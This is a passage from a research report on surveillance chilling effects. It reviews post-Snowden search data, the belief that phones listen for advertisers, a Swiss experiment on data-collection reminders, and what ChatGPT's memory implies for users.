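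After June 2013, searches for some privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a "small but definite change" in the United States, and mocked a claim circulating online that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

Google publishes a term's share of all searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches, so nobody can convert the 5 per cent into a count of missing searches. Salzberg also noted that the effect appeared smaller and was no longer statistically significant when Marthews and Tucker adjusted for additional variables in the 2017 version. This does not mean the effect was zero, but the 5 per cent estimate depends on which other variables the model includes.

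The most informative result is the difference between countries. In the United States, searches fell for terms that might interest the government but not for personally sensitive terms. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell.

The rival explanation that stories about the NSA crowded out stories about terrorism doesn't easily account for the drop in searches for "gender reassignment" outside the United States. It might account for fewer searches for "dirty bomb", since people would have had less reason to look terrorism up. Even that is doubtful, because much of the Snowden coverage was about terrorism and could just as easily have raised interest in the subject.

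### Going elsewhere, and going back to normal

People who stop searching for something on Google may search for it on another site instead. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, studied DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. They found an abrupt change in people's search behaviour from June 2013 and called it a chilling effect. Investors seem to have reacted less, since the share prices of the largest cybersecurity companies barely responded.

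The term "chilling effect" overstates what happens when people switch search engines. Someone who leaves Google for DuckDuckGo and types the same question has protected themselves and still gets an answer. The study is good evidence that people cared enough about the disclosures to act on them, but it also weakens the case that people stopped asking the questions that went missing from Google.

The same doubt is weaker for Wikipedia, which has no close substitute, although readers could have found the same facts through a search engine or in a book.

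Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website. Penney reports that the study found people changed their behaviour at once, but the new habits "faded quickly". Preibusch's data ran only from May 2013 to January 2014, so he had about a month of behaviour from before the disclosures for comparison. He also acknowledged that relying on Bing might have biased the results.

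Preibusch's and Penney's results conflict less than they seem to, because Preibusch mainly measured active steps to protect privacy, while Penney measured reading. A person might give up Tor after a week because it is slow, yet still hesitate to open an article on car bombs. But Preibusch's result fits Salzberg's longer series, in which readership of the sensitive articles recovered, and Büchi and colleagues' hypothesis that people mostly return to their usual behavior after a scandal.

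Surveys suggest that most people did not change their behaviour. In a Pew survey of Americans who had heard about the programmes, about a third said they had changed how they used the internet or the phone, and 13 per cent said they had avoided certain terms online (Strategic Study India, 2016). These numbers may be too high, because people often express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows.

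A small average change can hide a large loss for a few people. A 5 per cent fall in searches could mean that everyone searches slightly less, which would leave hardly anybody worse off, or that one person in twenty stops searching altogether, some of whom may badly need the answers. Page counts and search shares cannot distinguish these cases because they do not track individuals, as a later six-week Swiss experiment on reminders of data collection did.

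### Fear of the law or pressure to conform

If some people did hold back, there is more than one possible explanation. Schauer's is that people fear prosecution and do not trust the legal system to recognise their innocence. For example, someone might avoid an article on ammonium nitrate because a police officer could misread their interest in fertiliser.

Daniel Solove, whose list of privacy harms appeared in the previous section, gives a broader account that compares surveillance to pollution. In his view, surveillance slightly raises everyone's risk of many harms, such as a leak, fraud or a reputation as a deviant, and people become more cautious in general.

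Penney thought in 2016 that his results fit Solove's account better, since there was little sign that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. This is weak evidence because people can fear a prosecution that never comes, and the agency's secrecy gave them little basis for judging the risk.

In his 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney goes further and treats a chilling effect as a kind of social conformity. In his theory, people who feel watched and are unsure how the watcher will judge them do what they think others find acceptable. They need not fear a legal penalty, and the watcher need not be a government. Fear of the law explains why people leave things out, but pressure to conform can also change what they do say.

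The two theories have different implications for an AI assistant that profiles its users. If people hold back mainly because they fear the law, a company's profile should matter only where they think the police might see it, and it should have little effect on questions about marriage or debt. If people hold back to conform to social norms, the profile could affect any subject on which they worry about seeming odd or shameful.

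They might also still ask, but less truthfully. Someone worried about their drinking could tell the assistant that they have two glasses a night when they have six, or say that they are asking for a friend. The assistant's advice would then not fit their situation. Counting unasked questions would not capture this loss. The volunteers in Saha's study chose more "appropriate" language once they knew researchers were monitoring them, as the conformity theory would predict.

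The Google results partly support both theories, fear of the law and conformity. Americans cut back on searches that might interest their government but kept making embarrassing ones, which looks like fear of the law. People abroad cut back on embarrassing searches, which looks more like conformity. People may respond to whatever they think a particular watcher can do to them, in which case neither theory explains every case.

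The conformity theory also has trouble explaining private reading. A person who opens an encyclopedia article alone has no audience to conform to, so the theory applies only if readers imagine one. Unless researchers specify whose standards that audience holds, the theory can explain almost any result. A drop in reading about dirty bombs after June 2013 could be explained as people avoiding a suspicious subject, and more than a million views of the article on Hamas a year later, during a war, as people doing what everyone else was doing. In 2016, Penney explained the Hamas views more simply, suggesting that curiosity about the war outweighed any worry about the NSA, or that the war brought in new readers who had never worried about it. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to record what people consider acceptable before the surveillance becomes known, then see whether behaviour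 moves towards it.

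## The belief that phones listen for advertisers

Many people believe that their phones listen to their conversations so that advertisers can target them. Nobody has shown that this happens, whereas the surveillance that people learned about in June 2013 was real. Typically, someone mentions running shoes to a friend, sees an advertisement for them that evening and concludes that the phone was listening. This belief is the nearest thing to a large-scale example of people thinking they are being recorded when they probably are not.

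### How common the belief is

For *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in spring 2023. About 78 per cent of the Americans, 67 per cent of the Dutch and 53 per cent of the Poles said they had received an advertisement that seemed related to a recent offline conversation. The researchers asked everyone to rate possible explanations from 1 to 7, and asked people who had never had the experience to imagine it.

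| Explanation for the advertisement | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone or other device was listening | 4.69 | 4.02 | 4.23 |
| The conversation made the advertisement stand out | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.12 |
| Online data about the person's interests | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.26 |
| The person's earlier searches or shopping | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| Coincidence | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.51 |

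Among respondents, 72 per cent of Americans, 56 per cent of the Dutch and 57 per cent of Poles thought it at least somewhat likely that phones listen for advertisers. In all three countries, however, the average respondent thought earlier searches or shopping were a more likely cause of the ads. Many people evidently regard listening as one plausible explanation among several.

A 2021 British poll shows how much the wording of the question matters. In YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it's likely that their device is actively listening*, 66 per cent of Britons had noticed advertisements for a product after talking about it, but only 22 per cent thought eavesdropping was the cause.

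Segijn and colleagues had also asked respondents for an explanation in their own words before showing them the list. Among people who had received such an advertisement, 47 per cent of Americans, 20 per cent of the Dutch and 28 per cent of Poles wrote that a device was listening. Fewer than 3 per cent in any country wrote that the conversation had made them notice the advertisement, although people accept that explanation when somebody offers it.

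Belief that phones listen was stronger among people who often saw advertisements related to their conversations, and among those who saw the advertisement soon after the conversation. One reason respondents gave for their belief was a gap of only two minutes. A single survey cannot establish whether these experiences led to the belief, since a person who already suspects their phone will probably notice more suspicious advertisements. People who considered themselves good with technology were no less likely to believe that phones listen. People inclined towards conspiracy theories were more likely to, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.38, but one of the five statements used to measure that inclination was "I think organizations closely monitor all citizens". Someone can agree with that because they know how online advertising works, so the correlation is a poor reason to dismiss believers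 as paranoid.

### What technical tests have found

The largest test came from Northeastern University. Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, collected 17,260 Android apps and checked which ones requested permission to use the camera or microphone and which contained code to use them. They then used a program to tap and swipe through 9,100 of the apps, and searched everything the apps sent over the internet for pictures, video and sound.

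TechTarget reported that researchers found no evidence of apps secretly switching on the microphone and sending out the audio. They did find apps sharing images and video in ways users would not expect. Code from outside companies could record an app's screen and upload the recording, and Android required no permission for this.

The result makes widespread secret recording by ordinary Android apps unlikely, at least in 2018. But Pan and colleagues did not test iPhones or examine what apps did in the background, and many apps connect to the network while nobody is using them. They were also looking for media files, so they would have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few keywords.

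The later study *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) used a purpose-built router to log where unmodified Amazon Echo speakers sent data, and compared the advertisements that invented users with different interests received. Amazon and outside companies, including advertising services, collected data on how people used the speaker, and the interests inferred from it shaped the advertisements people saw on the web. What people say to a device can therefore affect their advertisements. But these were commands that someone had given the speaker on purpose, unlike a chat between friends picked up by a phone on a café table.

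Nobody seems to have caught a phone listening to conversations for advertisers, and technology companies deny using microphones in this way. But *Advertising Professionals' Views on Advertising Seemingly Related to Offline Conversations*, a 2026 survey of 74 advertising professionals, found no consensus on whether such advertising exists. This lack of consensus is weak evidence that it does, since few of them are likely to have seen how a phone maker's or social network's systems work, but it suggests that working in advertising is not enough to know.

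### How an advertisement can seem overheard

Ordinary tracking can produce the same experience. People talk about things that interest them, and their searches and purchases reveal the same interests to advertisers. The same interest then leads to both the conversation and the advertisement. A person may also have looked up the running shoes two weeks earlier and forgotten, while the advertising system kept a record of the search. A few American respondents in the 2023 survey suggested that the advertisement might reflect the interests of a friend whose phone was nearby. Any of these could explain why the couple saw an advertisement for a film service after leaving the cinema.

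Coincidence also produces more matches than people expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees 100 advertisements a day and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something they recently talked about. Over 30 days they see 3,000 advertisements and should expect about three matches. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

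People who see an advertisement that matches a recent conversation forget the thousands that didn't match. Psychologists use the word priming for the way one experience changes the response to the next. A conversation about shoes can make someone notice a shoe advertisement they would otherwise have scrolled past. When they see it two minutes after the conversation, it feels like proof that the phone was listening, even though the advertisement may have been appearing all week.

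### Why the belief is still reasonable

A person who knows all this could still suspect their phone, because companies have used microphones for advertising before. Pan and colleagues describe a company called Silverpush, whose software tracked what people watched on television by listening for sounds too high for them to hear. Earlier researchers had found 234 apps in Google's store that constantly listened for such sounds. The apps were listening for these signals rather than conversations, but their users could easily have missed the distinction. Smart speakers have also switched on by mistake, recorded private conversations and shared users' conversations with strangers.

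In 2023, the American media company Cox Media Group began offering local businesses a service called "Active Listening". Its marketing promised to capture "every casual conversation between two consumers" through smart devices, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening*. The news site 404 Media broke the story that December, according to Pixel Envy's *FTC Settles With Cox Media Group and Two Others Who Lied*.

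The claim was false, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In May 2026, the FTC announced settlements with Cox and two smaller marketing firms, alleging that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The Desk (2026) reported in August that the FTC had made the settlements final, with payments totaling $930,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that "active listening" began as a fancy name for ordinary targeting and that the sales team then took the metaphor literally.

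Even after the sales pitch for "Active Listening" had been exposed, *Technically feasible, ethically questionable?* (Krause and Groeppel-Klein, 2026) treated eavesdropping for advertisers as a real practice and mentioned the service as a sign of an emerging business. The paper also describes the practice as generally lawful once users have accepted an app's terms. The FTC took the opposite view for the United States, arguing that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to something so invasive, and that the service would have broken the law if it had worked. Ordinary phone owners can hardly be blamed for believing a sales pitch that two marketing researchers took at face value.

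### What believers do differently

No study appears to have measured whether believing that phones listen makes people say less around them. Segijn and colleagues raise the possibility, but they asked about beliefs and not behaviour. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that people felt more bad than good about conversation-related advertisements, a finding that is relevant to distress but gives little indication of whether people speak less.

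Krause and Groeppel-Klein's seven experiments come closest to testing what the belief causes. In one, 359 people watched a video of a message chat in which someone sees an advertisement for a dating app they had recently mentioned. In one version the person had mentioned the app aloud near a phone, and in the other they had typed it in a chat. Viewers rated the advertisement creepier in the spoken version, at 4.20 versus 3.26 on a seven-point scale. Those who found it creepier liked it less, and those who liked it less were less likely to click.

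In another experiment, 83 people came to a laboratory and helped choose a cooling fan, either by typing on an iPad or by speaking to the experimenter. Later each person saw an advertisement for the fan they had picked. It was clicked on by 21 per cent of the speakers and 38 per cent of the typists, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group. The two groups found the advertisement about equally creepy. Among the speakers, those who thought somebody had listened in were more uneasy than those who did not, though people who are quick to suspect eavesdropping may be more uneasy to begin with. The researchers also excluded some participants who misjudged where the advertisement came from, which weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

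Even a clear result would provide little evidence about chilling effects, because a person who ignores an advertisement for a fan has not given up anything they wanted to say or read.

In *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, Strycharz and Segijn (2024) asked more directly about holding back, using a survey of 334 people and an experiment with 536. They compared online profiling with watermarking, in which a phone's microphone detects a sound hidden in a television programme so that the phone can show a matching advertisement. Watermarking accounted for most of the chilling effects, which were more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. This fits the idea that people mind the microphone more than a record of their browsing. Watermarking is a real technique, but it does not require anyone to follow a conversation.

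A second paper by the same pair, *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* (2024), shows what such effects consist of. Apparently using the same survey, Strycharz and Segijn told people that advertisements may be deliberately timed to appear on television and phone at once, then asked what they would change. Changes to the phone, such as removing apps with access to the microphone, averaged 3.90 out of 5 among Americans and 3.66 among the Dutch. Watching less television or avoiding certain programmes averaged 3.27 and 3.04, close to the middle of the scale. They conclude that people were mostly not inclined to change their behaviour, which fits the answers about television but understates people's willingness to make changes to their phones.

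People often don't carry out intentions like these. Acting on the most popular ones would also mean giving up little. Someone who blocks an app's microphone is protected and can keep talking, much as the people who moved from Google to DuckDuckGo could keep searching. In a 2019 interview study that Krause and Groeppel-Klein summarise, some smart speaker owners likewise muted or switched off the device in intimate situations. The loss would be conversations that people didn't have because a phone was in the room, and so far nobody has counted those.

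Researchers could test whether the belief makes people avoid subjects near their phones without deceiving anyone. They could recruit people who believe their phones are listening, give a random half good evidence that they are not, and ask everyone over the following weeks which subjects they had avoided near a device. If the informed half talked more freely, the belief had been limiting what they said.

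### Responsibility for a false belief

Because of the earlier objection from unreasonable fears, this report holds people responsible for someone's fear only if their conduct made that fear reasonable. The phone-listening belief meets that condition, but several parties contributed to the belief.

Cox cannot have created the belief that phones listen for advertisers. YouGov found it in Britain in 2021, and Segijn and colleagues did their survey months before 404 Media's report. At most, Cox gave people who already suspected their phones a better reason to do so. It is still the obvious candidate for blame because it allegedly lied, and although it aimed those claims at businesses, a company that advertises a listening service can expect the public to hear of it. The settlement money goes to the businesses that bought the service. A phone owner who spent two years worrying about the pitch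 gets nothing, although the order forbids the companies from making false claims about voice data again.

The large advertising platforms are a harder case. They have denied listening, and as far as anyone has shown, the denials are true. It seems unfair to hold a company responsible for a belief it has publicly contradicted, or to blame it for guessing well about its customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's Active Listening Settlements* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that people doubt the denials partly because Silicon Valley spent more than two decades presenting itself as all-knowing to sell advertising. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives another reason in Malwarebytes' *Is your phone listening to you?*, saying that companies collect so much data, so covertly, that "it really feels like they're listening to us".

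Cohen's point seems right, and it makes the platform responsible because of its secrecy. A person who sees an advertisement that fits them uncannily well usually cannot find out what produced it. Zhang found that many people assume companies "do everything to collect data for money", and a microphone would be an obvious way to do that. The platform knows which records it used, or could find out far more easily than the customer. By keeping that information to itself, it leaves people to guess, and it bears some responsibility when they guess wrong. It is less responsible if it shows a customer where a particular advertisement came from and the customer still believes the phone was listening.

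People who believe their phones listen to them are wrong about the microphone but right that a company has worked out what is on their minds. Correcting their mistake should therefore relieve only some of their distress. In the dating app experiment, people found the advertisement less creepy when it was based on a typed message, but they still rated its creepiness 3.26 out of 7.

AI assistants can cause the same confusion. Suppose a user types a message to an assistant about their divorce, forgets doing so, and months later discusses the divorce with a sister while their phone is on the table. If the assistant mentions the divorce the next day, the user may well conclude that the phone was listening. A provider could clear this up in seconds if it kept a link from each remembered fact to the message it came from. A provider that chose not to keep those links would share the blame for the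 mistake, even though it had recorded no audio.

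## A six-week Swiss experiment on reminders of data collection

In autumn 2023, researchers in Zurich ran a six-week experiment in which people read news stories, some of them about online data collection. After each story, the researchers asked how comfortable the readers felt about looking things up, giving opinions and revealing facts about themselves. Festic and colleagues published the results in 2026. The experiment addressed a broader version of a question nobody has tested, which is whether people who think their phones are listening say less around them.

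Unlike the studies of the Snowden disclosures, this experiment randomized what each participant read and when, so a bombing or a summer holiday cannot explain the results.

### Nineteen prompts

The participants belonged to a YouGov panel and were internet users aged 16 or over in German-speaking Switzerland. The main analysis covers the 827 people who answered at least 12 of the 19 prompts. Their average age was 47, and about half were women. The researchers told participants the study was about online news and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

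Participants received a prompt every two or three days. It opened with a short notification, followed by a news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating or health apps. Each article had a control version and a surveillance version. For example, one control article covered a new abortion ban in some US states. The matching surveillance article covered women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data against them under such a ban.

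At every prompt, each person had a 70 per cent chance of getting the surveillance version, whatever they had read before. Someone who answered all 19 prompts would typically read about 13 surveillance stories and six control stories.

The researchers had based these reminders on qualitative work about what makes people feel watched. Odermatt, Festic and colleagues (2025) later published that work in *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance*. In a pretest with 2,974 people, the articles made readers feel more watched, while a notification about data use had no significant effect of its own.

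After each article, the researchers measured three outcomes:

- **Searching.** Participants said whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information on the subject. Those who did had to run the search and paste in a link.
- **Sharing an opinion.** Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel giving their opinion on the subject on an online service they liked.
- **Disclosing.** Participants answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID. They could choose "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online" instead of yes or no. The researchers left this question out for subjects where it would have been too intrusive.

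### The same person at different moments

Some people are always wary online, whatever they have just read. To separate this from the effect of the stories, Festic and colleagues compared each person's answers after surveillance stories with the same person's answers after control stories. The difference is a within-person effect. Leaving out age, gender and education, their model for opinions is:

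comfort of person *i* at prompt *t* = *aᵢ* + *bᵢ* × (1 for a surveillance story or 0 for a control story, minus person *i*'s average) + *c* × *t* + error

Here *aᵢ* is the person's usual level of comfort, *bᵢ* is how much a surveillance story changes that person's comfort, and *c* is the general trend from one prompt to the next. Comfort fell on all three outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of a surveillance story | 95% confidence interval |
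|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Down 0.17 points on a five-point scale | 0.13 to 0.21 points |
| Searching | Odds of being comfortable multiplied by 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Disclosing | Odds of being comfortable multiplied by 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

A drop of 0.17 points would result if about one in six answers fell by one point and the rest did not change.

The other two results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.87 means that the odds are 13 per cent lower, not that 13 per cent of people stopped searching. Suppose a person would feel comfortable searching after 60 per cent of control stories. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A surveillance story multiplies them by 0.87, which gives 1.305. Converted back to a chance, that is 1.305 ÷ 2.305, or 56.6 per cent, a fall of 3.4 percentage points.

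From the same starting point of 60 per cent, the odds ratio of 0.77 for disclosing lowers the chance to 53.6 per cent. For a person starting at 90 per cent, the chance would fall only to 87.4 per cent. These figures apply to one person with a given starting point. The average change across a varied population is usually a little smaller, because a story makes little difference to people who nearly always or hardly ever feel comfortable.

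Counts of page views after June 2013 could not show whether everyone had held back slightly or a few people had stopped altogether. In the Swiss data, the effect on opinions seems to be spread fairly widely, since the model's estimates for individuals range from a drop of about half a point to a rise of 0.17. However, the model assumes that individual effects follow a bell curve, which could hide a handful of people who stopped completely.

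Women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, a gap twice the size of a surveillance story's effect. Older and less educated people were also less comfortable. But the stories did not reduce any of these groups' comfort with sharing opinions significantly more than other people's. The models testing for such differences in comfort with searching and disclosing did not produce usable results.

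### People who read more of the stories

Festic and colleagues also tested for a between-person effect: whether people who happened to get more surveillance stories over the six weeks were less comfortable on average than people who got fewer. People who had read more of the stories were less comfortable searching (*p* = 0.031), but there was no significant difference for opinions or disclosing.

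These mostly null results provide little evidence either way, because the design produced little variation in how many surveillance stories people read. Everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of getting one at each prompt, so most people would have read between 11 and 15. For opinions, the estimated difference between reading only surveillance stories and reading none is a drop of 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the true drop could be zero or close to a full point.

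The searching result seems to be weaker evidence that effects build up with repetition than Festic and colleagues take it to be. Even if the effect of every story wore off by the next day, people who got more surveillance stories would have a slightly lower average, because more of their answers came straight after one. For searching, this alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points between someone who read only surveillance stories and someone who read none. The estimated gap is 19 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 37, which includes the three points expected without any build-up. The searching test is also the only one of three such tests to reach significance.

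### Whether small effects add up

The size of the harm depends a good deal on how long the effect lasts. Someone whose willingness to search drops slightly for a minute after reading the news has lost almost nothing. The loss would be larger if, as Büchi and colleagues hypothesise, people do not fully recover between reminders.

The experiment's numbers can be used to illustrate how small effects could accumulate. Suppose each surveillance story lowers comfort with opinions by 0.17 points and people recover 90 per cent of that drop (an invented rate) before the next prompt. After 13 stories, the remaining drop would be 13 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.22 points, which is more than the effect of any one story.

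Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first and last prompts. Disclosure fell, with the odds of answering the personal question dropping by about a third, while searching showed no clear trend. In *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024) suggested that the fall in disclosure reflects build-up and the rise in opinion-sharing reflects recovery. But recovery would only return people to their starting level, and comfort with sharing opinions ended above it. An explanation that covers both a rise and a fall is also hard to test.

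The trends may have nothing to do with surveillance. People could have become used to the questions or come to trust the researchers, and the later topics may have been easier to talk about. Real events could also have contributed, and the project's web page, University of Zurich's *The Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, lists monitoring the media for data scandals among the project's methods. The researchers would have needed a group that never read a surveillance story to separate these causes, but they considered such a group unfeasible.

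The existing data could still provide a better test. By chance, some control stories came after a run of surveillance stories and others came after more control stories. If the effects linger, people should be less comfortable when a control story came after surveillance stories.

### What participants said afterwards

In April and May 2024, 33 of the participants took part in five two-hour focus groups at the university. None had worked out what the experiment was about. A 24-year-old woman had once noticed that the text at the bottom of a notification had changed, but hadn't thought much about it. This is evidence that participants were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

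The researchers had planned to compare people who held back after surveillance stories with people who did not. They reported finding no one in the second group, so they compared more affected people with less affected ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with their own model, which implies that about one person in six stayed as comfortable sharing opinions or became more so. They may have counted a person as affected if any of the three outcomes fell. With at most 19 answers per outcome, chance alone would often produce a fall in at least one.

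Participants then saw their own results, and most were not surprised. Some said they held back more in daily life than in the study, because they trusted the university and had agreed to take part. Festic and colleagues conclude that the experiment probably underestimates chilling effects. Participants' trust in the university is a good reason to think so. But they already knew the study's purpose when they made these comments, and an expert on it was in the room presenting the findings, so their agreement that they censor themselves is weaker evidence than their behavior before they knew.

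### Whether feeling watched caused the drop

At every prompt, participants also rated four statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 after surveillance stories and 3.69 after control stories. The gap was 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and for the trend over time. With thousands of answers, this gap is statistically significant, but it is a very small change in how watched people felt.

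The 0.04-point rise in feeling watched is also small next to the 0.17-point fall in comfort with opinions. If the stories lowered that comfort only by making people feel more watched, a person who felt one full point more watched would become about four points less comfortable, which is the entire length of the scale. Even with the unadjusted gap of 0.08, the drop would be about two points. Either the four statements missed most of what the stories did to people's sense of being watched, or the stories lowered comfort in some other way.

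The statements may plausibly have missed an effect of the surveillance stories. They measure a settled belief, and most of the variation in the answers was between people rather than from one prompt to the next. A story might bring an existing belief to mind without strengthening it, and Büchi and colleagues give this kind of reminder an important role in their theory. The control condition also contained reminders. Everyone had to consider up to 19 times whether their every move was watched, and most people read a control story only days after a surveillance story. Both would have narrowed the gap between the conditions.

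The other possibility is that the stories worked partly through their content. Experiments that use information to change a belief rely on the exclusion restriction, which *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) defines as the condition that group assignment affects what people do only through their beliefs. The paper warns that information may also work through emotion. The Swiss design avoids one well-known problem by giving everyone a story. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) points out that comparing people who got information with people who got none mixes up the effect of the content with the effect of receiving anything.

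But the two versions of a story differed in more than the mention of data, so readers could have reacted differently to them without feeling watched. The article on period-tracking apps was about people in danger, which could have made readers anxious about the whole subject. Its topic was also narrower, and many people who have a firm opinion on abortion bans have none on period-tracking apps. They may well feel less comfortable discussing a topic on which they have no opinion.

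The researchers had evidence that could have helped settle this. For two of the 19 subjects, the sexual grooming of children online and household electricity use, the surveillance story did not make people feel more watched, so they left both out of the main analysis. If feeling watched causes the drop in comfort, comfort should not have fallen on those two subjects. A drop there would mean that something else in the stories had an effect. Two subjects are too few for a firm answer, but the comparison would have been worth reporting.

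A cleaner experiment would use three versions of each story. In the first, a woman faces prosecution because of data from her phone, and in the second, because a neighbour reported her. The third mentions no prosecution. If comfort fell more after the phone version than after the neighbour version, the difference would point to surveillance rather than danger in general.

*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a later survey of 898 people who had just taken part in the experiment. It examined another part of the theory, the expectation that something bad will happen. People who noticed or thought about data collection more often also reported holding back more. The expectation of bad consequences accounted for about 15 per cent of this association for searching, but no reliable share for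 expressing opinions or disclosing information.

That pattern is strange, because people expected much more trouble from giving opinions or personal details than from searching. Daoust-Braun and colleagues suggest that people who post may be thinking about friends and strangers as well as institutions, which would fit Penney's view that chilling effects are a kind of conformity. A survey taken at one moment cannot establish which of these things causes the others. The question about holding back also named surveillance as the reason, so people already worried about it may have been more likely to agree.

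The experiment shows that stories about data collection make people less comfortable, but not how much of the effect comes from feeling watched.

### Comfort and behaviour

The three outcomes differ in how closely they reflect behaviour. The question about comfort with posting opinions is hypothetical, since nobody had to post anything. A person may feel uneasy and post anyway, or feel comfortable and never post. The researchers measured this outcome most precisely, but it is also the furthest from an actual loss.

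The personal question comes closer, because people either gave the information or withheld it. But withholding it is not obviously a harm. Festic and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing less may be a considered response to a real risk. Someone who declines to tell a research panel about a vaccination also loses very little.

Searching is the most relevant outcome for this report, because a person who doesn't search may go without an answer. The pasted link is also evidence that a person searched, not just that they intended to. But the measure mixes reluctance to search with other reasons for not pasting a link. Pasting a link shows the researchers what a person has looked at, so some people may have been willing to search but not to be seen searching. Others may not have wanted the bother. In the focus groups, some participants guessed that the study was testing how well or how quickly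 they could find information. If the narrower surveillance stories were harder to look up, some of the apparent caution could be lack of effort. The coding also has no category for people who said they were comfortable but pasted nothing.

In 2022, Büchi and colleagues recommended recording behaviour unobtrusively, for instance through activity logs, because people may not notice that they are holding back. They also advised questioning people close to the moment, which the experiment did, but it did not use logs. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) provides a standard questionnaire, which should make studies easier to compare, but it still depends on people noticing and reporting that they held back.

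### From news stories to chatbots

The experiment did not involve chatbots. Its results for searching and disclosing are the most relevant to them, because asking an assistant about a symptom involves both. The result for opinions is less relevant, because posts on online services, unlike chats with an assistant, usually have a human audience.

People may disclose more to chatbots than to search engines. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and one had talked to it at length about their father's death. Most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that follow-up questions led women to give details about their sexual and reproductive health,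 even though they often thought chatbots were riskier for privacy than search engines. This extra disclosure could easily offset a drop of a few percentage points after a news story.

A reminder from the assistant could also be much stronger than a news story. The Swiss articles were about other people's data, whereas an assistant that brings up a user's miscarriage from a chat three months earlier shows that it has kept a record of them personally. Users may also trust the company behind the assistant less than the Swiss participants trusted their university. Some of these differences would strengthen the effect and others would weaken it, so nobody can estimate its size for chatbots from the Swiss figures.

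In the survey by Daoust-Braun and colleagues, the link between noticing data collection and holding back from searching was not significantly weaker among people with a stronger need to search for information online. However, 87 per cent of people reported a strong need to search, compared with fewer than 8 per cent for sharing opinions, so the survey had little chance of detecting a difference. It also asked about a general need to search, which may not reflect how badly a person wants an answer to a specific question, such as what a lump they have just found might be.

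The Swiss design would be fairly easy to adapt to an assistant. With its users' consent, a provider could randomly vary whether the assistant opens a chat by mentioning something it remembers, while storing the same information either way. Researchers could then count how often each person asked about health, money or relationships, and check whether any difference lasted a week. They would measure behaviour rather than comfort, and every reminder would concern the user's own profile.

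## ChatGPT's memory and what its users believe about it

ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since 2024, and since 2025 it has also drawn on their past chats more generally. How users react to this memory depends partly on what they think it does, and they are often mistaken.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, saved memories, came out in April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes went out of date, so ChatGPT might still suggest restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home.

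In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT use past chats even if they had never produced a saved note. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reviews the chat history and selects what to carry forward. Paying subscribers got the change first, and it was on by default. VentureBeat reported that the change had raised fears that ChatGPT was "listening" to its users. People say the same about their phones, but ChatGPT did have a record of what they had typed. By July 2025 the new memory had reached the free tier, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The article's writer had once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT had remembered the dislike ever since.

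The current system dates from June 2026 and relies much more on dreaming. It also revises its notes as time passes, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and to free users over the following weeks.

OpenAI's own examples show how much memory can change ChatGPT's answers. When a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory lists the main sights. With memory, it suggests restaurants that take reservations, because the user dislikes cramped solo seating, and warns that the hotel must have strong air conditioning. When another user asks for a takeaway that is still open, ChatGPT with memory starts from the neighbourhood where the user lives. Neither user mentioned these details in the question. The answers are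 more useful, but they also show each user that ChatGPT has kept details about them.

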